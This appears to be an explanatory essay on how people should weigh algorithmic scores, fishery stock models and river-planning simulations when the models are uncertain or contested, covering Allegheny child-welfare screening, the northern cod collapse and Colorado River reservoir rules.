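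With the original data, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. With the corrected data, the staff were 2 points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They added that the tool's targets were the wrong measure of the staff's decisions, because the staff were trying to do something else.

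### Bail judges and hospital admissions

Human judgement does less well in studies of other settings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, although a minority did better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do well where the people alone were better than the AI.

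The trial by Grimon and Mills in Colorado points the other way. Using a sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly chose the reported families for whom social workers could access a score much like Allegheny's. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. They could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose screening teams had the tool. Those teams didn't investigate more families overall, and they didn't simply pick the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed them to think about what had changed at home. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the score alone would have, but this is less certain because the trial had no group of families for whom decisions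 were based only on the score.

This study is unusually useful because its outcome measure comes from hospital records, which show injuries whether or not the agency ever visited the family. This avoids much of the circularity of using removals as the outcome. But hospital records miss harm that never brings a child to hospital, including much neglect.

Grimon and Mills think the workers in their study succeeded because they had information the algorithm lacked and knew what went into the score. This fits the meta-analysis. It also suggests that there may be no general answer to whether people should be able to override algorithms. If a few judges improve on the algorithm and most do worse, a single rule for all of them will either let most make worse decisions than the algorithm or stop the few from making better ones.

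### How much weight a worker's estimate deserves

Suppose the score and a screener each estimate the percentage chance of some outcome for a family. Suppose also that both estimates are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many families, and that their errors are independent, so the error in one doesn't help predict the error in the other. The standard statistical rule for combining them is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is its average squared error, so that the more precise one counts for more.

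If the variance is 4 for the score and 16 for the screener, the weight on the score is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.8,

and the screener gets the remaining 0.2. The variance of the combined estimate is

0.8² × 4 + 0.2² × 16 = 3.2.

This is lower than the score's own variance of 4, so the screener improves the result even though she is much less precise than the score. If the score corresponds to a 30% chance and she estimates 35%, the combined estimate is 31%. Weighting the two equally would give a variance of 5, which is worse than ignoring her. An override, which replaces the score with her estimate, gives a variance of 16.

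An override can still be right when she has unusually good information about one family. If a doctor has just told her how the child broke his arm, her variance for this case might be 1, and the same formula then gives her 0.8 of the weight. A fixed weight for all cases would not account for this better information.

The rule fails if the screener's estimate relies on the same data as the score. Suppose she reads the same records as the model, makes the same errors, and adds some of her own. Her variance can still be 16, with 4 from the score's errors and 12 from extra noise. The best weight for her estimate is then zero, because it adds only noise. A county that kept the weights at 0.8 for the score and 0.2 for the screener would get a variance of 4.48, not the 3.2 it expected. It would also treat her agreement with the score as confirmation, even though both rely on the same evidence.

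The rule also fails if the score and the screener estimate the chances of different outcomes. Suppose the score estimates the chance of removal, the screener estimates the chance of serious injury, and for a certain kind of family the chance of removal is 10 points higher. The mixture then estimates neither chance. The table gives the average squared error in each case.

| Situation | Score alone | Screener alone | Mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 |
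|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, same outcome | 4 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Screener repeats the score's errors | 4 | 16 | 4.48 |
| Different aims, judged by removals | 4 | 116 | 7.2 |
| Different aims, judged by injuries | 104 | 16 | 67.2 |

In the last two rows neither estimate has changed, but the screener looks incompetent in one and far better than the score in the other. If the difference were 10 points for every family, the county could subtract it. Correcting for it is harder when it varies between families, for example because agencies remove children from poor families more readily at the same level of danger.

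Real screeners fall between these cases. They read many of the records that the model uses, but they also hear the caller's allegations, which the model doesn't receive. Making a recommendation before running the tool helps to keep their judgement separate, though that separation may weaken as staff turn over. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the score more closely than colleagues who had decided cases before the tool existed. A second reading of the same records adds little when the software works, but it is a good safeguard against faults. It let the Allegheny staff catch the wrong scores.

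### What an override policy needs

A county that wants to know which overrides to encourage has to record the reasons for them. A screener might write "The father moved out last week", which is a fact missing from the score, or "An old prison sentence shouldn't count against her", which is an objection to how the model uses a fact it already has. The county can check the new fact against later events, but the objection may be a disagreement about values, and if many screeners share it, policymakers ought to hear about it. In interviews summarised in the county's 2024 review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score and were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Asking for reasons only when staff depart from the score would make this worse, so the county could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agree with the score.

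The county also has to measure the results and tell staff about them. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners before the tool never learned what happened to the families whose cases they decided, so they had little chance to improve. The 2024 review promises feedback on overrides that "may either improve or weaken performance". But individual records will be noisy. If a screener dismisses 30 high-scoring reports and the true injury rate is 5%, she should expect one or two injuries, but could easily see none or three by chance. It would take a long record to identify screeners who outperform the tool, as a minority of judges beat the algorithm, so the county would do better to start by comparing types of reason for overrides across all its staff.

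None of this works until the county and its staff agree on which outcome to use in judging both the score and the overrides. If the county gives screeners feedback based on whether children were removed from their homes, it will train them to imitate the model, even where they had been right to aim at something else. Showing several scores for different outcomes, which the county says is one option, would at least make the choice of outcome visible.

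Families also have a stake in that choice. The review describes discussion groups in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, were mostly negative about such tools and wanted affected families to have more say in their use. The county thought many of their concerns were unjustified, and it has some evidence for that view on racial gaps. But an investigation burdens parents who have done nothing wrong. Measuring removals or hospital admissions doesn't capture that burden, so a screener who spares such a family a visit gets no credit under either measure.

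## Northern cod and precaution as a limit on the optimiser

In the 1980s, Newfoundland's inshore fishers came to distrust the model behind Canada's cod quotas. They thought the stock was shrinking, while the government's scientists thought it was growing. Unlike a screener in Allegheny County, who can ask to overrule a score they distrust, the fishers had no power to ask for the model to be overruled.

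Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Inshore fishers caught them with traps and nets in summer, when the fish came to the coast to feed. Offshore trawlers could also catch them in winter, when they gathered in deep water to spawn. In the century before 1950, the catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year, with no obvious sign of decline (Harris, 1990, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*). Foreign trawlers then pushed the catch to 807,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had dropped to 139,000 (Baird and Bishop, 1986, *Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*). In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and set out to rebuild the stock.

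### A fifth of the fish

The federal Department of Fisheries and Oceans planned to let fishers take about 20% of the catchable fish, by weight, each year. This was fairly cautious, because the department could have aimed for a higher rate and a larger yield. Its scientists estimated the stock every year, and the minister set a quota to match. The quota rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 tonnes in 1984 and stayed there until 1988.

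A rule like this is only as cautious as the estimate it uses. A quota of 266,000 tonnes is a fifth of 1.33 million tonnes. If the sea holds half that much, the same quota takes 40% of the fish while the department still believes it is taking 20%.

The scientists estimated the stock by working backwards from catches. If fishers landed a million seven-year-old cod this year, at least a million six-year-olds were alive last year, and more if some died of other causes. Once a generation has passed through the fishery, its original size is fairly clear, but this takes about five years. A quota depends on the fish still in the sea, so the scientists needed a separate measure of their abundance. They used research surveys and the trawlers' catch rates, which are the amount of fish caught for a given amount of fishing.

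A catch rate measures how dense the fish are where the trawler fishes. Suppose a stock halves and the survivors crowd into half the area. The density there stays the same, so a captain who can find them catches as much per hour as before. Catch rates also rise when captains learn the grounds or buy better equipment. In both cases the model will overestimate the stock.

Scientists disagree about how much of the error in the 1980s came from relying on commercial catch rates. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that this reliance was one of the two main causes of the overfishing. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, defended most of what the department, their employer, had done. They estimated that catch rates followed the stock reasonably well until about 1984 and overstated it in 1985 and 1986. The gap was widest after 1988,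 when catch rates stayed high while the stock fell. They also identify other mistakes. From 1982 to 1984 the scientists combined the catch rates of the fleet that fished before 1977 with those of the fleet that replaced it, although the two fleets caught fish at different rates from the same size of stock. A 1986 research survey, which did not depend on the trawlers' catch rates, then gave a result that was far too high and inflated the next year's estimate.

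### From the Keats report to the moratorium

Inshore catches fell from 106,000 tonnes in 1983 to 72,000 tonnes in 1986, and many fishers blamed the trawlers. In *The Science of Cod*, a special issue of the department's magazine, Jackson and Coady (1988) answered that the adult stock had grown fivefold since 1976. They reasoned that the trawlers' catch rates would have been falling if trawling were depleting the stock, but those rates were rising. This argument was partly circular, because the catch rates had helped to produce the estimate of stock growth.

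The magazine suggested that cold water had kept the cod away from the shore, or that the cod had stayed on the banks to eat young capelin, a small fish that is their main food. Cold water was a weak explanation for 1986. Lear's *Factors which may have contributed to the relatively lower inshore cod catches* found that temperatures were about normal that year, and the catches still didn't recover.

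In 1986 the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association asked researchers at Memorial University to check the department's work. *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (Finlayson, 1991) describes their study, known as the Keats report. The researchers compared the department's successive estimates for the same year and found that it had lowered its estimate in every case they checked. Its estimate of the 1977 stock, for example, had fallen to about 45% of the figure it gave in 1980. The department dismissed the report as superficial and biased because the researchers had spent only four weeks on it and the fishers' association had requested it.

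The minister then appointed a task group of outside scientists under Dayton Alverson, an American fisheries biologist. Finlayson reproduces figures from its 1987 report for fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish. The department was aiming for a rate of about 0.2. A rate of 0.45 removes about a third of the fish in a year.

| Year | Department's first estimate | Department's estimate in 1987 | Task group's estimate in 1987 |
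|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 1980 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1982 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1984 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1986 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The department had revised its first estimates more for older years. The task group roughly doubled the newest figure, as anyone who expected the pattern to continue would have done. But in its summary the group said only that earlier estimates of growth "may have been overly optimistic". Finlayson suspects that the members were reluctant to embarrass colleagues, though he admits that other explanations are possible. The department's regional director, Eric Dunne, wrote in *The Science of Cod* that nobody had questioned the credibility of its advice.

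Early in 1989, with two more years of data and a better statistical method, the department's scientists concluded that the quota would have to fall by half to meet the 20% target. The minister cut it from 266,000 tonnes to 235,000 and appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University. By then the scientists and the inshore fishers agreed that the catch was too high. The minister still had to choose how much income to give up now to protect the stock, and chose to give up little.

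Harris reported in February 1990 that fishing mortality was at least 0.45. His panel urged the government to bring it below 0.30 at once and to 0.20 as soon as possible, though the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The quota for 1990 was still just under 200,000 tonnes. On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a moratorium, which he presented as short-term. It directly affected about 19,000 fishers and plant workers and destroyed or damaged up to 20,000 other jobs.

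### How good was the fishers' evidence?

The inshore fishers were right that fishing was much heavier than the department believed. Harris found it had been at least double the planned rate since 1977. He thought the department might have treated the fishers' scepticism as a warning if it had been less committed to the idea that its strategy was working. At his hearings, people told him that some kinds of knowledge can't go into a mathematical model but still deserve attention, much as Polanyi had argued.

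The inshore fishers' most visible evidence, their falling catches, was ambiguous. According to Murphy and Shelton, inshore catches fell in the mid-1980s because few of the cod born in 1976 and 1977 had survived to a catchable size. Yet the stock as a whole grew by about 60% between 1980 and 1985. When the larger generations born in the early 1980s reached the inshore nets, catches rose again, and the trap fishery boomed across much of the region until just before the moratorium. Many fishers wanted the department to use inshore data in its model, but simply adding their landings would have suggested a recovery when the stock was about to collapse.

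Catch per unit of effort would have been more informative. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* reports that between 1980 and 1991 catch rates fell by 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets, while fishers worked harder, used finer meshes and left their nets in the water longer. But the department had no usable records of effort for boats under 35 feet, which landed most of the inshore catch. The same study estimates that inshore fishers' unreported catches may have tripled by the end of the decade, so the fishers also contributed to the bad data.

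Neis, Felt and colleagues (1996) interviewed fishers in two Newfoundland bays and identified several things that fishers' knowledge could add to an assessment, including how the ease of catching cod had changed. A skipper knows how much more he catches because of a new echo sounder, and scientists need that information before they can tell whether a rising catch rate means more fish.

A correct quota might not have prevented the collapse. The department's current model estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing peaked at a rate of 2.5 in 1992–94, enough to kill more than 90% of the older cod in a year. Some of those deaths may have been unreported catches.

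### Turning precaution into a number

The 20% target didn't depend on how uncertain the stock estimate was. During the 1990s fisheries bodies adopted rules that did. A United Nations agreement of 1995 told countries to set limits for their stocks and keep the risk of crossing them very low. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, made this precise. The manager sets the largest catch that satisfies

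P(stock < limit) ≤ 0.05,

where "stock" is the weight of the spawning fish and "limit" is the level below which they may no longer produce enough young. Catch is the objective and the inequality is a constraint.

To apply the constraint, ICES uses a buffer. Suppose the scientists' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation σ. If σ = 0.2, the true stock is within roughly 20% of the estimate about two times in three. On a bell curve, 5% of cases lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. The chance that the true stock is below the limit is therefore exactly 5% when

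ln(estimate) = ln(limit) + 1.645σ,

which is the same as

estimate = limit × exp(1.645σ).

With σ = 0.2 this gives exp(0.329), or about 1.4. If the limit is 100,000 tonnes, the estimate has to be at least 139,000 tonnes. The table shows the minimum ratio of the estimate to the limit for other values of σ and levels of risk.

| σ | 10% risk | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 1.26 |
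| 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.54 |

More uncertainty means a larger buffer, so fishers gain from better surveys, but also if scientists understate σ. In the 1980s, by contrast, the quota did not depend on how certain the scientists were.

The buffer protects against random error, but the department's errors mostly went one way. If an estimate of 139,000 tonnes is twice the true figure, the stock is about 70,000 tonnes, far below the limit, but the calculated risk is still 5%. One safeguard is to base σ on how far past estimates moved as new data came in, which is the comparison the Keats report made. This doesn't help much when experts can't agree on a model, because then there is no single σ to use.

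Somebody also has to choose the limit and the 5%. Biologists can estimate how many young fish a stock of a given size will produce, but they can't determine what chance of failure people should accept. A town that depends on cod and a country that could import its fish may reasonably want different numbers. Even 5% isn't obviously small. With an independent 5% risk each year, the chance of falling below the limit at least once in 20 years would be 64%. The real figure would be lower because a healthy stock is likely to be healthy the next year too.

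### Does precaution also forbid closing a fishery?

In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein (2005) argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If governments must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they cannot allow fishing, which could destroy the stock, and they cannot ban it, which could destroy the coastal towns. Leaving the quota unchanged is also risky, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to guide people only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

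The 5% rule gives a definite answer, but Sunstein could point out that it limits only the chance of a depleted stock, not the chance of an abandoned village.

Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, replies by narrowing the principle. He defends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under conditions he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

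In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel (2015) argues that consistency requires applying the standard of evidence and harm that justifies a precaution to the precaution itself. If the precaution fails the test, the precautionary principle can't recommend it. Among the precautions that pass, the government should pick the least costly.

In early 1989 the minister could have kept the quota, halved it or closed the fishery. Probabilities were unreliable, since later assessments had been doubling earlier estimates of fishing mortality, and losing the stock was a realistic possibility that would be a disaster. Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up is harder to meet. A plant worker whose job disappears when the quota is halved doesn't think of her wages as a gain she can easily forgo. She might if the government guaranteed her an income,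 as it did for many people after 1992. On Gardiner's view, compensation can therefore help make precaution reasonable.

Steel's test gives a clearer result. If the standard is to avoid anything that, on credible evidence, could ruin most of the coast's fishing communities, it rules out the old quota. It probably also rules out immediate closure, given what happened in 1992. Halving the quota, as the scientists had calculated, passes because it would have shut some plants but probably not ruined most towns. Sunstein's objection is therefore a reason not to assume that closure was the cautious choice, but it doesn't show that every option fails a precautionary test.

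By July 1992, both closing the fishery and keeping it open threatened the towns, so the government couldn't choose on consistency alone and had to compare the harms. Closure was easier to defend then because the fishing jobs would have ended anyway if the stock had vanished.

The same reasoning doesn't always favour closing. The department estimates that fishing mortality has stayed below 0.05 since 2004, while mortality from other causes has averaged 0.47 since 1995. Stopping the last small inshore fisheries would have saved relatively few fish, at a high cost to the people who depended on them. (Sunstein himself accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments count what it costs, so the three are closer than his objection suggests.)

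### A new limit and a reopened fishery

Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) describes the spawning stock as stable from 2016 to 2024. But scientists had revised the assessment model and the limit in October 2023, and under the new limit the stock was no longer in the "critical zone".

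The department now sets the limit at 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch, and counts a stock above 80% of that level as healthy. It estimates the 2026 spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the limit, with a 70% chance that the stock is healthy. The permitted catch from all sources was 21,317 tonnes in the 2024–25 season and 42,867 tonnes in 2025–26. In June 2026 the fisheries minister, Joanne Thompson, raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%.

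Environmental campaigners objected. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) calculates that foreign fleets and the recreational fishery bring the total above 65,000 tonnes. In *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, the group attributes the "healthy" label largely to the lower limit and says there is not meaningfully more cod in the sea. That is a fair account of the change in 2024 but too strong for 2026, because the department's estimate of the spawning stock rose by 60% in those two years. The department also acknowledges, however, that the stock's status has improved more between assessments than the amount of fish alone would justify.

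One reason the limit can fall is that cod now weigh less at each age, which changes the stock size that would give the largest catch. The department treats such changes as a reason to recalculate the limit, while Oceana treats low productivity as a reason to fish less. If the sea can no longer feed as many cod, the old limit may be unreachable, and keeping it could close the fishery permanently, but a lower limit makes a depleted stock look normal if the sea could recover. Choosing the limit is partly a biological question and partly a question of what state of the sea Canadians want to restore.

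Under the ICES formula, the estimated risk from a given catch depends strongly on where the limit is set. The department projects that if catches stayed at 42,867 tonnes, the stock in 2029 would be 2.48 times the limit, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 6.25. That interval implies a σ of about 0.47 and a buffer of about 2.2 times the limit, so the projected stock is above the buffer and passes. The implied chance of falling below the limit is about 3%, which matches the department's figure. If the limit were a third higher and the projected stock were the same size, the chance would be about 9%.

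The department estimates that with a catch of 64,301 tonnes a year, slightly less than Oceana's total for 2026, the stock would have a 5% chance of being below the limit in 2029. A rule capping that chance at 5% would allow a catch of about that size at most. Canada hasn't adopted such a rule for northern cod or defined a maximum removal rate for it. The 5% estimate also assumes that capelin stay as plentiful as they were in 2024–26. Capelin collapsed in 1991, have never returned to their old numbers and are hard to predict. The projection leaves out that uncertainty, so the real risk is probably higher.

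In the 1980s, inshore fishers thought scientists were overestimating the cod stock, but their union now wants higher estimates. FFAW-Unifor (2026) welcomed the new assessment and said that its members had reported strong signs of rebuilding for years. In both periods the fishers' observations suited their interests, which is a reason to check them but doesn't make them wrong. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) found that the model had been underestimating the spawning stock. In 2026 the scientists stabilised the model by leaving out tagging data since 2020, which conflicted with the surveys and reported catches. They still don't know why fishers have been returning so few tags.

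A limit on risk also doesn't determine who gets the fish. The 2026 decision cut the inshore fleet's share from 80% to 70% and raised the offshore and midshore quota from 3,800 to 11,806 tonnes. According to FFAW-Unifor's *Detailed Background on 115000MT Northern Cod Commitment* (2019), the idea that offshore boats should stay away until the total quota reached about 115,000 tonnes, nearly twice its present level, dates back to 1994. The risk to the stock could be the same under either division.

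### Harvest rules that a program learns

Managers usually set the catch limit from an estimate of the stock, using a simple formula called a harvest control rule. The standard precautionary version specifies two stock levels and a maximum fishing rate. It allows no fishing below the lower level, raises the permitted rate in a straight line between the two levels, and holds it at the maximum above the upper level.

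Researchers have begun using reinforcement learning to look for better rules. In this method, a program tries many actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the most reward. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) compares the standard formula with the same formula after a computer has tuned its three numbers, and with neural networks that can learn a rule of any shape. One network receives only the estimated weight of the stock, and another also receives the average weight of the fish. The comparison helps show how much managers gain from better numbers and how much from a more flexible rule or more information.

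Montealegre-Mora and colleagues (2023), in *Pretty Darn Good Control*, tested a learned rule in a simulated fishery with three interacting species. It did better than two standard rules, one that catches a constant share of the fish and one that leaves a constant amount in the sea. The learned rule was much like the second, but the amount it left depended on how abundant the other species were. For northern cod, a similar rule might leave more cod in the sea in some years and less in others, depending on how abundant capelin are.

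These gains come from simulations, and a learned rule can exploit whatever its simulation gets wrong. If the program only loses some reward when the stock falls below the limit, a large enough catch can make a 10% risk worthwhile. To keep the risk to 5%, the designer has to measure how often each rule lets the stock fall below the limit and reject any rule that does so more than 5% of the time. Those tests should include simulations that the program never trained on, such as one in which the trawlers' catch rates stay high while the cod disappear.

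## The Colorado River and planning when experts disagree about the model

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. It irrigates 5.5 million acres of farmland and drives the turbines of two large dams. Native fish live in the stretch through the Grand Canyon. Thirty Native American tribes also use the river or claim a share of it. Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming form the Upper Basin. Their runoff collects in Lake Powell, and the dam there releases water through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, the reservoir that supplies the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada.

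Water managers in the basin measure water in acre-feet. One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and typically supplies three households for a year. According to Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026), use and evaporation together averaged 13.1 million acre-feet a year between 2020 and 2024. The Lower Basin used 6.5 million, the Upper Basin 3.8 million and Mexico 1.4 million, and the rest evaporated.

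The rules for running the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. They tie cuts in deliveries to the level of Lake Mead. When the lake drops below 1,075 feet above sea level, the Lower Basin gets 333,000 acre-feet less than its normal 7.5 million, and below 1,025 feet it gets 500,000 less (Smith and Bonham, 2025, *The Colorado River Basin Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool*). Arizona bears nearly all of these cuts and California none. The states agreed to further measures in 2019, but those were not enough to offset the drought either. According to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026), by the summer of 2026 the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since May 1957, before Lake Powell existed.

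### Which river to plan for

When the seven states divided the river in a 1922 compact, they assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year. They based this on unusually wet years, and the flow has since fallen by about 20%. Matt Jenkins (2025), in an article for the Water Education Foundation, describes how hard it has been to find a better estimate.

The flows measured over the past century include the wet years that misled the negotiators. The record since 2000 excludes those years, but 25 years is a short sample if the drought is partly due to chance. Tree rings extend the record back about 1,200 years and show that 2000–2022 was among the driest periods of its length, according to Zeff (2024). But old trees grew in a climate without today's warming. Climate models include the warming, yet one set of projections ranged from under 5 million acre-feet a year to more than 45 million,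 twice the size of the 1983 flood that nearly tore apart Lake Powell's dam.

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, had hoped that climate models would narrow the range, but its modellers found that the projections didn't match what the river had done over the previous 10 to 20 years. In 2009 a climate scientist warned one of them that these models were research tools, never meant to supply the probabilities water managers wanted. The team gradually stopped trying to calculate long-term probabilities.

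The choice of record affects who bears the losses, because planning for a drier river means cutting deliveries sooner. If wet years return, farmers will have left fields unplanted unnecessarily. If the cuts are too small and the drought goes on, the reservoirs could run too low to release water. A post on the water blog Inkstain, *Taking climate change seriously on the Colorado River* (2021), relays a warning against treating today's 20% decline as the baseline, since the flow may fall further. The warning is partly a claim about climate and partly a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

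A rule like the one for fish stocks, which caps the risk of a bad outcome at 5%, needs a probability that everyone accepts. Reclamation didn't have one, so it turned to Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, did much to develop. Analysts using it test each policy in many possible futures instead of asking which future is most likely. They look for "robust" policies, which do acceptably well in most of those futures.

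### How the search works

Reclamation and the University of Colorado Boulder combined the bureau's existing simulation of the river with Borg, a search algorithm developed at Penn State. *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* (2023) shows how the combination works for cuts at Lake Mead.

In that study, a policy lists the lake levels at which cuts begin and the size of each cut. Borg generates a policy, and the river model calculates its effects on the reservoirs and on deliveries. The model returns eight scores, including the share of time Lake Mead is below 1,000 feet and the average yearly cut to the Lower Basin. Borg then combines features of the policies that scored well, makes some random changes, and repeats the process thousands of times.

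Boston's timetable algorithm multiplied each cost by a weight and added the results. Borg keeps its eight scores separate and discards a policy only if another does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose one policy keeps Lake Mead higher than another and also cuts deliveries less. Anyone who cares only about those two measures can ignore the second policy. If the first policy instead keeps the lake higher but cuts deliveries more, both remain, because choosing between them would require a weight. In this study, 463 policies remained.

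The search usually relies on a narrow set of flows, often the historical ones, so the policies are then tested in harder conditions. The researchers ran all 463 policies through 500 futures. Each future combined a sequence of river flows, drawn from measurements, tree rings or climate projections, with a level of Upper Basin demand and a starting level for each reservoir. Smith and Khaya say Reclamation works in the same order, searching on observed flows and then testing in a wider range of futures. This takes less computing, but the search may discard a policy because it did badly in the wetter past, even though it would have done well in a severe drought.

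Finally, the researchers narrowed the list, starting with limits from earlier work: Lake Mead below 1,000 feet less than 10% of the time, Lake Powell below 3,490 feet less than 5% of the time, and an average cut under 600,000 acre-feet a year. They kept 14 policies that met each limit in at least 70% of the futures and that no other policy beat on all three counts. They then checked how each policy did in its worst future and removed five that could impose a single-year cut at least a million acre-feet larger than under the other nine. From those nine, they chose four for people to discuss, including one that favoured storage and one that favoured small average cuts.

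Borg's searches could also go badly wrong. In one test, Reclamation's team set it to make shortages as rare as possible over 30 years. The resulting policy avoided cuts for as long as possible, until Lake Mead was too low to release any water and the Lower Basin lost six million acre-feet at once, roughly what it uses in a year. The measure counted how often shortages happened but not how large they were, so their size went to an extreme, which is roughly what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about missing goods.

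Reclamation and the states ended up designing their own policies and using Borg's as a benchmark. Since November 2023, anyone has been able to register for a web tool, build a policy from 56 combinations of rules for the two reservoirs, and test it against 8,400 possible sequences of flows. According to Smith and Bonham, Reclamation loaded Borg's policies into the tool beforehand partly as "cover", so that a negotiator could try out an idea anonymously.

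### Who chose the measures

The Lake Mead study uses eight measures developed in earlier research by Elliot Alexander, a graduate student whom Reclamation later hired. All eight concern storage, releases or shortages, and none covers fish, tribal water or places of religious importance.

At least one of the measures also involves a legal dispute. It records how often the ten-year flow from the Upper Basin to the Lower Basin falls below 75 million acre-feet. Brenda Burman, who runs the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson, says the compact requires 82.5 million, according to *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts*. The extra 7.5 million is half of what the United States owes Mexico by treaty over ten years, and the two basins disagree about who has to supply it. A policy that delivered 78 million would meet the measure's threshold but fall short of what Burman says the compact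 requires.

The web tool has a much wider selection of more than 100 measures, including one for native fish conditions in the Grand Canyon. Environmental groups, the National Park Service and the US Fish and Wildlife Service used it to prepare their comments on the federal plan. Reclamation also ran training sessions. Its page for the *Integrated Technical Education Workgroup* lists one from September 2023 in which academics from Boulder explained the measures and how to judge robustness. Outsiders could therefore decide which measures mattered to them, although they chose from a list that Reclamation and its partners had written.

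Some interests fit badly into such a menu. Biologists can express what a fish needs as flows and temperatures, at least roughly, but there is no comparable unit for what a river means to people who hold it sacred. Other interests are easy to count but still get left out, because a shortage measure records cuts in water that somebody already receives. *Native American tribes' Colorado River water rights deal stalled by 4 states* (Hager, 2026) shows a man filling a tank at a well on the Hopi reservation in northern Arizona. If he gets no river water now, his position will look the same on that measure under every shortage policy.

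The tool also doesn't model how users share a shortage. It can show that the Lower Basin would lose a million acre-feet, but not how much of that would come from a city, a farm district or a tribe.

### Two policies and four futures

Suppose the parties have narrowed the list to two policies, P and Q, and agreed on scores for how well each does in four possible futures. The fourth is a severe drought.

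| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

They still need a criterion for judging each row. Some criteria use regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future. P's regret is 0 in each of the first three futures and 6 in the drought. Q's regret is 3 in each of the first three and 0 in the drought.

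| Criterion | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all futures weighted equally | 7.5 | 6.75 | P |
| Worst score | 0 | 6 | Q |
| Share of futures scoring at least 5 | 75% | 100% | Q |
| Share of futures scoring at least 8 | 75% | 0% | P |
| Largest regret | 6 | 3 | Q |
| Average regret | 1.5 | 2.25 | P |

The parties could agree on every score and still disagree about the policy. A city with no other source of water has reason to look at the worst score. A farm district that can survive one ruined year, perhaps because it has insurance, may prefer the higher average. Agreeing to minimise regret wouldn't settle the matter, because regret can be summarised in more than one way. The Lake Mead study averages regret across futures. In this example, that must rank the policies the same way as the plain average, because each policy's average regret is its average score subtracted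 from the same number. An agency that minimises its largest regret will choose the other policy.

Weighting the futures equally is still a guess at probabilities, because it gives the drought a weight of one in four. If the drought's weight is q and the other futures share the rest equally, P averages 10(1 − q) and Q averages 7(1 − q) + 6q, which is 7 − q. P is ahead as long as q is less than a third. If an analyst adds a second severe drought with the same scores as the first, P's average falls to 6 and Q's to 6.6, and Q wins. So the argument over whether to use tree rings or climate models matters here too, because it determines how many of the futures are dry. The worst score isn't affected by the number of droughts, but it depends entirely on the most extreme future somebody chose to include.

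Ranking policies by their largest regret also has a defect, because adding a policy that nobody wants can change which of the others ranks first. Suppose Borg finds a third policy that scores 14 in the first future and 0 in the others. Nobody wants it, since its largest regret is 10. But the best available score in the first future is now 14, which raises Q's regret there to 7. P's largest regret is still 6, so P now ranks ahead of Q. People who disagree about risk could all see this as a reason for caution about the criterion, especially when a search algorithm supplies thousands of policies and some of them are absurd.

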